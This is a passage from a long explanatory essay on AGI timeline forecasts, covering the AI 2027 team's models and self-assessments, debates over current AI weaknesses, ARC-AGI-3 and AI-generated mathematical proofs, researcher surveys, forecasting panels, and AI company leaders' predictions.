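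The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team therefore guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and estimates when the index will reach the level that corresponds to that revenue. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

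All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. He hadn't worked out the results before choosing his inputs. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the team admitted it might have subconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its existing views. He also partly borrowed his doubling time from Lifland and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied.

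Each forecaster then adjusted the combined result. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His final 80% range runs from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ends in April 2030. Both men used the same software, so the 40-year difference comes from their judgement.

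### The project's grades for itself

In February 2026 the team compared the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario, using quantities it could measure, such as benchmark scores, revenue and spending on data centres. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the figure was 70–90%, depending on which measures the team counted and how it combined them.

Kokotajlo also used this pace to make another forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a milestone set 20 months after publication would arrive after about 27 months. He therefore expected an Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the true pace was 60%.

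Averaging hides large differences between the measures. Second Thoughts, another newsletter, pointed out that by the team's own estimate AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue stood at 80% of the prediction, and a member of the team replied that it had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. The team said the research shortfall was partly because it had overestimated how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

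The August review also compared the scenario's events with what had happened so far. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and pours resources into computing power by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. OpenBrain is also secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, a standard the team thought real companies hadn't met. The scenario was closer on the gap between American and Chinese models, which it put at about six months, compared with the team's later estimate of seven.

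The team graded its own predictions, and in August it dropped some older ones from the comparison, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. But it also published its estimates in a spreadsheet, so critics such as Second Thoughts could dispute individual numbers.

### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion about research speed in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In nine months, the team's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research had gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. Some of that change may reflect a real acceleration, but some must come from switching to a new source of evidence.

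Speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. For example, suppose half of all progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI isn't speeding up. The other half then has to go 2.4 times as fast. If that half depends equally on researchers and on chips for experiments, researchers need to be nearly six times as productive.

The team tried several simple extrapolations. If AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing good experiments) kept improving at the recent rate, it would reach the SAR level in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating from its employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The first two extrapolations leave out any further speedup from automation, so they may be too late. The mid-2028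 estimate could be too early if employees exaggerate their productivity.

The team also reused its August model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for the uncertain inputs. The team kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of these, a SAR arrives by February 2027. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the speedup grew more slowly in the remaining simulations than in most of those kept before.

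Few simulations could pass this filter. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance under the August model. When something so unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, and the simulations that match the new figure may be wrong about what comes next. The team looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion, and said it had published quickly and might have made errors.

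Publishing the model in August at least made it possible to measure how surprising METR's result was. A forecaster with only a hunch could have claimed in November to have expected roughly that result, and nobody could have disproved it. Publication also lets other people change the model's assumptions and see how the forecast changes. METR notes that one of its researchers has built a simplified version.

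Much of the case for 2027 still comes from a single study, and Anthropic redacted most of its key evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's report "is missing too much". METR's Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. On thezvi, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many of them should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

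Modelling can't make up for uncertainty in the 1.7 estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have sped up progress by 1.24 times, barely more than the 1.2 the team tried for May, leaving almost no acceleration to extrapolate.

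## Observed weaknesses and the claim that they will soon be fixed

People who expect AGI soon mostly agree with their critics about what today's AI systems do badly, but they disagree about how long these weaknesses will take to fix. Five weak areas come up often: learning from experience, lasting memory, reliability, research judgement and physical skill.

A language model stops learning when its training ends. An employee gets better at a job over the years, but a model that has done the same job a thousand times does it no better the next time. It can often adapt well within a single task by using notes and earlier messages. But the notes change only what the model reads, and whatever didn't fit into them is lost.

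Memory depends partly on the software around a model, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The official software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with this software, and 38.3% with OpenAI's software, which kept the reasoning and summarised the older moves. So engineers can fix some memory problems without a better model, at least for the length of one game, though keeping track of a client's preferences for three years is harder.

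AI systems are still unreliable on long tasks, as OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks show. Small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without one.

Research judgement means choosing a question worth answering and telling early whether an approach is working. METR found that the most important parts of model training at Anthropic still depend on people.

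Robots are still clumsy with unfamiliar objects and rooms. This matters to forecasts of full automation, such as Erdil's, but not to definitions of AGI that cover only knowledge work, such as Alexander's.

### How many new ideas?

Some researchers think that present methods will close most of these gaps as models grow. Alignment researcher Abram Demski defends roughly this view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with fellow researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Larger models generally learn more from the same amount of data, so Demski thinks some of today's failures may occur because the models are too small. He compares a language model to a parrot trained on the whole internet, which might do well on textbook examples and still struggle with new ones. He also expects models to handle longer contexts and reason better within them, which would partly make up for what they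 can't learn permanently. Most AI researchers who answered a survey published in 2025 doubted that scale alone would be enough.

Hassabis expects scale to do much of the work but thinks AGI may also need one or two more breakthroughs. Since he expects AGI in two or three years, they would have to come soon. Demski gives a reason to think they could. In about four years, AI companies had twice added something important to plain text prediction: training on people's judgements of answers, with ChatGPT in 2022, and training on problems with checkable answers, with the first reasoning models in 2024. Suppose ideas of that size keep arriving at random, one every two years on average:

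| New ideas still needed | Chance of finding them all within four years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 5% |

Someone who thinks one idea is missing can therefore be fairly confident that it will be found by 2030, while someone who thinks five are missing should almost rule out finding them all by then. Nobody knows how many are missing. The calculation also assumes that the companies' next discoveries will be ones AGI needs.

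Yann LeCun thinks these weaknesses won't be fixed soon, because AI companies are taking the wrong approach. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that her eyes send her brain about two megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text is a poor way to learn how the world works, and he left Meta to build systems that learn to predict events from video and other sensory data. One weakness of this argument is that people who are blind from birth receive far less data but grow up just as intelligent.

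Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in a September 2025 interview with Patel that language models predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen. He thinks that without a goal in the world, a model can't tell whether it did the right thing, so it can't learn on the job. Training on checkable problems does give models a goal of sorts, but only until training ends. Sutton's objection therefore still fits how companies use their models, though they could change how they use them without abandoning language models.

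Neither man's argument implies that AGI is far off, because if it needs a different method, someone might find that method next year or in thirty years. Byrnes, for example, expects a new kind of AI and is very worried about it.

Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that the problems with AI agents were solvable but would take about a decade. He had led the self-driving team at Tesla, where he found that each added "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, took about the same amount of work. He recalled that his team gained two or three nines in five years. At that pace, getting an agent from 90% to 99.9% would take roughly three to five years, and OpenAI's agents are well short of 90% on research tasks that take a person two hours.

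### Failed predictions on both sides

In January 2022 LeCun argued that language models would never learn some things from text, such as that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed no text explains this because it's too obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't know it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

Believers have made equally bad predictions. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's cars could already steer themselves along a motorway, and there seemed to be only a few rare situations left to solve. Tesla opened its first small robotaxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car to watch for mistakes.

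An AI's failure at a task today disproves the claim that it already has that ability, and a later success disproves the claim that it never would, but neither result shows when AI will gain the abilities it still lacks. LeCun's example remained unsolved for about a year and Musk's few rare situations for at least six years, and it would have been hard to tell beforehand which problem was easier.

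### Does passing a test mean the same thing for a machine?

According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would produce it by then. He said he would also have disagreed with an estimate of 15%, but he found 60% baffling.

Demski argued that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school child, GPT-2 like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school student and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learned from text that humans wrote. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it. But he thought newer training methods had raised the limit, because a model that learns from people's ratings can in principle learn to give the best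 answers people can recognise, and a model that learns from problems whose answers can be checked can go beyond that.

They agreed on many of the facts. Demski had found that language models could explain category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, without any mistakes that he could see. But when he asked about a new idea that wasn't in the textbooks, the models made basic errors. A person who could explain the subject that well would almost certainly have coped with the new idea.

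Benson-Tilsen's main argument is about this difference between people and machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examiner gives a candidate a 10% chance of understanding category theory. If 90% of people who understand it would pass her exam and only 2% of the others would, a pass raises that chance to 83%. Now suppose the candidate is a language model trained on every textbook, which would pass 95% of the time if it understood the subject and 60% of the time if it didn't. A pass then raises the chance from 10% to only 15%.

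He says people were right to conclude from chatbots that machines were more capable than expected, but they should also have concluded that holding a conversation takes less general intelligence than they used to think. Demski accepted a version of this, since he had once expected fluent conversation to come with much more understanding. But he thought the models had some ability to form new ideas and that it would grow. He also worried that critics were picking out whatever AI hadn't done yet and calling it fundamental.

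When Demski asked for a test that would settle the matter, Benson-Tilsen answered that tests in general are a poor guide. People who design one need tasks that are short, easy to mark and fairly similar to one another. Those are the tasks that companies can most easily train for, so success on them is weak evidence about slow, original work. He did offer three things that he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

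1. Come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their colleagues' concepts.
2. Do insightful science on their own.
3. Match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data.

Later he thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less data.

Demski's evidence on data was the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child hears. Some of these models reached GPT-2's level. Benson-Tilsen didn't see why this mattered, since GPT-2 is far worse than current models. Demski replied that small teams had done this on small budgets, and that he had once thought it impossible. His inference that a large company could reach GPT-4's level the same way is a guess, but not an unreasonable one.

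Demski also compared AI progress to water that has risen exponentially behind a dam and is now several feet deep. Benson-Tilsen answered that another dam, the supply of human text, had opened upstream and was now fully open. Benson-Tilsen added that other dams might open later, but that nobody could extrapolate from the recent rise.

Neither man's case depends entirely on whether AI can be creative. Demski argued that AI only has to do the laborious parts of research, because people would then have more time to think of new methods. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would help but doubted it would more than double the speed of research. Most researchers never have the kind of ideas he considered necessary, and he thought the companies were mostly working on something else. METR measured faster progress at Anthropic, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement because the progress was on the company's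 existing line of research.

Someone at their live debate compared Demski's case to whack-a-mole, in which researchers fix one weakness and another appears. Demski accepted the comparison but pointed out that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again. This is a good reason to expect the known gaps to close eventually, but it doesn't show how many gaps there are. Demski's 60% estimate depends on there being few enough to fix by 2030.

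### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system picks up new skills rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out what changes between the grids in each pair, then makes the same change to a new grid.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and that each puzzle was solved by at least two of the people who tried it. The best AI models scored about 3% in May 2025. The winner of that year's competition reached 24%, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, still thought AGI would need new ideas. By July 2026 the best models scored above 90%.

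ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harder test, made up of hundreds of games in which the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026, and that the test's creators took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

That score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. This harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model selects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

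The second harness also made Astra's score depend much less on how hard the model was set to think. Across the available settings, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the second. Memory therefore seems to have been most of what Astra still lacked in these games. Some news stories compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this comparison and gives the fair one, 62.7% with 7.8%.

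ARC Prize, a group of careful sceptics who built the test, had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could finish. They turned out to be wrong within six months. They had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves among those who completed each level. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. The foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which weakens any objection that it changed its standard afterward.

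Part of Benson-Tilsen's complaint about tests doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-3, because a model can't succeed at its games by repeating textbooks. The rest still applies, because the games are short, easy to mark and similar in format. But the results show that a score near zero is no reason to expect a gap to last. A forecaster who concluded from the 0.5% score in March that human-level play was years away would have been badly wrong by September.

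### The mathematical proofs

In 2025 Demski complained that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer versions only made the errors harder to spot. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked together on whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and found that it can. The search took 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, took another 17.

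A successful check in Lean means that the conclusion follows, which rules out the kind of error Demski complained about. People still have to compare the code with the problem, because code that defined a smooth flow wrongly, for instance, could pass the check and leave the real problem open.

Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team did this for Navier-Stokes and found that the Lean code doesn't match OpenAI's written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not accepted the result when International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* appeared about two days after the announcement.

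On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is roughly one group of results for every 11 problems, an impressive rate for open research questions but too low to make the model reliable.

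Three more claims followed on 26 October:

| Claim | Computer check | What people outside OpenAI have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth Navier-Stokes flows can break down | Yes | Hansen's team thinks the code solves the problem |
| The October manuscripts | 300 main results from 719 manuscripts (about 42%), by OpenAI's count | Very little so far |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Yes, according to OpenAI | Experts have the proof |
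| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension | None reported | Experts have the proof |
| Yang-Mills theory has a sound mathematical basis | Yes, about a million lines of code | Five physicists accept that the code matches the problem |

The 42% figure comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), and OpenAI's statement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes from The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. The hypothesis is that there is a limit to how fast any method can solve certain hard problems. Refuting it doesn't make those problems tractable, so it leaves the assumption behind the Ingenia theorem intact.

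OpenAI chose the five physicists, who announced their verdict on 10 November. They published the Lean code, so others can repeat the check, but they have not released the 1,147-page written proof. They "do not claim to fully understand" the proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Few people understand the October proofs either. The day after their release, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the problems on the list. She said the AI's proof read like the work of someone "on psychedelics", although it has a Lean certificate.

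The computer-checked results are strong evidence that language models can do original mathematics. They also fit Demski's claim that training on checkable answers can take a model past human level, since mathematics is about as checkable as any subject. How far this carries over to research whose answers a computer can't check is still unknown.

Benson-Tilsen's first prediction hasn't clearly failed, because it was about new concepts and people chose the 4,000 problems. The proofs may contain concepts that mathematicians will come to value, but somebody has to understand them first. The Yang-Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such groundwork, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".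 If an AI solved it in the next year or two, that would be much harder to reconcile with Benson-Tilsen's views.

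## Surveys, expert forecasts and the statements of company leaders

Few people can read a 1,147-page proof or judge how many ideas AI still lacks, so most people who expect AGI soon rely partly on someone better informed, such as a forecaster they trust or an engineer at an AI company. This is often sensible. People who have never read a medical study know that smoking causes cancer because doctors agree that it does and have studied decades of deaths. But nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and the groups that might count as experts disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

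80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups. All five had shortened their estimates in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable. The charity concluded that the forecasts neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to estimate when such machines would be feasible rather than when companies would adopt them. The combined forecast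 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The year 2047 comes from an average of all the responses, not from the middle researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 45% and 40%. The average is 60%, so the group's date falls before 2040, although two of the three think AGI by then is less likely than not. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

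The wording of the question mattered even more. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. People who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

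They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, again better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. They never have been:

| Survey | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
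| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or estimated when companies would replace their staff, despite instructions not to.

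AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from having asked different kinds of people. The typical researcher probably doesn't have a settled date in mind and works one out when asked. A writer can therefore quote 2042 from this survey to show that experts expect AGI fairly soon, or 2098 to show that they don't.

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. It didn't publish the results until September 2026, so the respondents had not seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026 when they answered. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

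### How good are the researchers' guesses?

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. The results could be misleading if people who worry about AI were more willing to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents, sending many reminders and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, according to its *FAQ*. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates.

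The clearest bias found in the survey may have made its forecast date too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

A low response rate is probably a smaller problem than the difficulty of the question. AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough guesses, and researchers can publish a paper on image recognition without any skill at forecasting. The answers about mathematics show how rough the guesses are. In 2023 the researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the date in the 2024 survey was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof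 less than two years later. Even if the Clay Mathematics Institute takes years to accept the proof, the researchers' dates will almost certainly have been decades too late.

In 2024 they expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2042, but not to solve a famous mathematical problem until 2054. It's hard to think of a consistent view that would produce both dates, although different people answered the two questions, and beating human mathematicians doesn't guarantee a solution to any particular problem.

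The researchers have done better on other tasks. Alexander joked in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody had foreseen the AI revolution except the 352 experts whom Grace asked about it in 2016. An early scoring gave their answers a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The experts' score would have risen to 0.29 if they had expected everything to take two-thirds as long, and to 0.25 if they had expected it to take 1.2 times as long. So their forecasts weren't consistently too late or too early, but they were only a little better than always saying 50%.

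### Does AGI need a breakthrough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI soon, as Hassabis does, though people often cite the survey as evidence against short timelines.

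A small poll from October 2026 suggests that quite a few researchers now combine these views. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers:

- 22.3% said that AGI already exists.
- 24.3% expected it within two years.
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
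- 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

The first three groups make up 66% of the sample. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to 118.4%, at least 18% must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists already or will within five years.

At a 2024 workshop called "How Far Are We From AGI?", only 16.6% of the 138 researchers polled expected AGI in five years or less. Opinion has probably shifted since then, but comparing that poll with the Cybernews poll can't show by how much. The Cybernews poll was a small online one and used a fairly easy definition of AGI: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. It also ran the week OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts, which may have affected some answers.

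### Forecasting panels

If AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, people who forecast for a living or as a hobby might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, people who work on AI policy and superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests). In April and May 2026 it asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than doing the work of an average employee. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed.

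The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's dates on the condition that AGI arrives this century. The experts' median is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. News reports tend to leave out the condition, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on the experts' figures.

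The panellists also have to forecast one another's opinions. If AGI arrived in 2035 and half the panel spent five years denying it, the correct answer would be 2040. Similar wording led to a reporting error in an earlier round, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. titotal, who had also criticised the AI 2027 model, objected that these are different things. A panellist who was certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" would think a majority almost impossible. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* carries a note on the correction.

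Another problem, according to a commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, was that the institute gave the panel a few scenarios to choose from, and even the baseline scenario was too optimistic about AI. Panelists who expected less progress than that had no good way to say so.

Some of the panel's forecasts from spring 2026 already look slow. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The superforecasters' date was 2028, and the general public's was 2037. In March 2026, Mythos Preview already had a four-hour horizon at that success rate. At the recent pace, the horizon would double to eight hours in about four months. The experts may not have seen Mythos Preview's result when they answered, and METR hasn't reliably measured any newer model.

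Superforecasters have raised their estimates considerably. In a tournament that ended in October 2022, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI existed, and about a 20% chance that he would by 2050. Their 2026 answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047, though under a different definition.

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and its dates are the earliest of these. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both questions list specific tests, and the harder one includes a long conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and the assembly of a complicated model car from its instructions. No test involves doing a job for a year, so a system might pass them all and still not be AGI as most people mean it. An AI that could run a laboratory might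 also fail because its robot hands couldn't assemble the car.

Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus estimates of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five by 2025. That is a large change, given that the forecasters could all have looked at the same trends earlier. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has almost no settled forecasts for testing a forecaster's accuracy. Superforecasters' skill comes from hundreds of questions about elections, wars and prices that had answers within a year or so, and nobody knows how much of it carries over to a unique event that may be decades away.

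### Company leaders' dates

Company leaders give the earliest dates, and some of those dates have already passed. Elon Musk posted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. In just under two years, his predicted date had moved one or two years later, so his forecast still put the milestone almost as far away as it had in 2024.

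Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. The 90% forecast was plainly untrue of the software industry in September 2025, though it came true late at his own company, Anthropic. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, and it has since reported a figure above 90%.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both men's predictions as missed, along with a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Altman had written only that this "may" happen, and programmers were using agents heavily by the end of that year, so the mark depends on what counts as joining the workforce. By September 2026 the website had settled five forecasts and counted one as correct, the prediction that an AI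 would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because the website collects the loudest predictions, this 20% success rate is weak evidence of how often company leaders are right in general.

Demis Hassabis has a better reputation for caution, and his forecast for AGI has moved earlier. In March 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. At Davos in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Later in 2026 he shortened his estimate to two to three years, which is before the earliest date in his March 2025 forecast. He may have seen something that changed his mind, but he also spoke more loosely in some of these interviews than in others.

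### Reasons to believe them and reasons not to

A company's leaders see its models before the public does. The OpenAI model behind the Navier-Stokes proof, for example, was still unreleased when the company announced the result. Leaders also know how much computing power they have ordered and which experiments have recently worked.

But this advantage mostly lasts only months, because a model that a company finishes in August may reach the public by winter. Early access should therefore help leaders a lot in predicting the next six months, but much less in predicting 2030. It doesn't make insiders agree, either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

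Leaders also have reasons to exaggerate. They have to persuade investors to pay for data centres that may lose money for years, and talented researchers to choose their company over a rival. Predicting AGI in two years helps with both. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that venture capital depends on promises of this kind. Ordinary technological hype usually ends in disappointment within a few years, because customers can see what the product does. What he calls deep hype lasts longer because it promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite later time, so nobody can check it now. Defining AGI vaguely also helps sustain the hype, because investors with different hopes can all support the same project.

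His account fits a promise of AGI "one day" better than a short timeline, because people can check a short timeline, as they did with Musk's prediction for 2025. A leader can still avoid being held to a prediction by changing the definition or moving the date, as Musk's history shows. The paper is theoretical and analyses what the leaders say and whom it benefits. Having an interest in a forecast doesn't make it false, and Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't test whether the leaders' forecasts are less accurate than other people's.

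Spending is better evidence of what leaders believe than interviews are. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as informed bets by people who stand to lose money. Companies probably wouldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on a story they had invented for investors. But a data centre can pay for itself by running chatbots and coding agents even if AGI never arrives, so the spending shows confidence in demand for AI more than confidence that AGI will arrive by a particular date. Leaders who sincerely expect AGI soon can also all be wrong.

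The staff of AI companies are probably sincere, but people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to join these companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and that they are six times as likely as the others to join a leading AI company. Then 60% of the companies' researchers will expect AGI within five years, even if nobody learns anything new after being hired.

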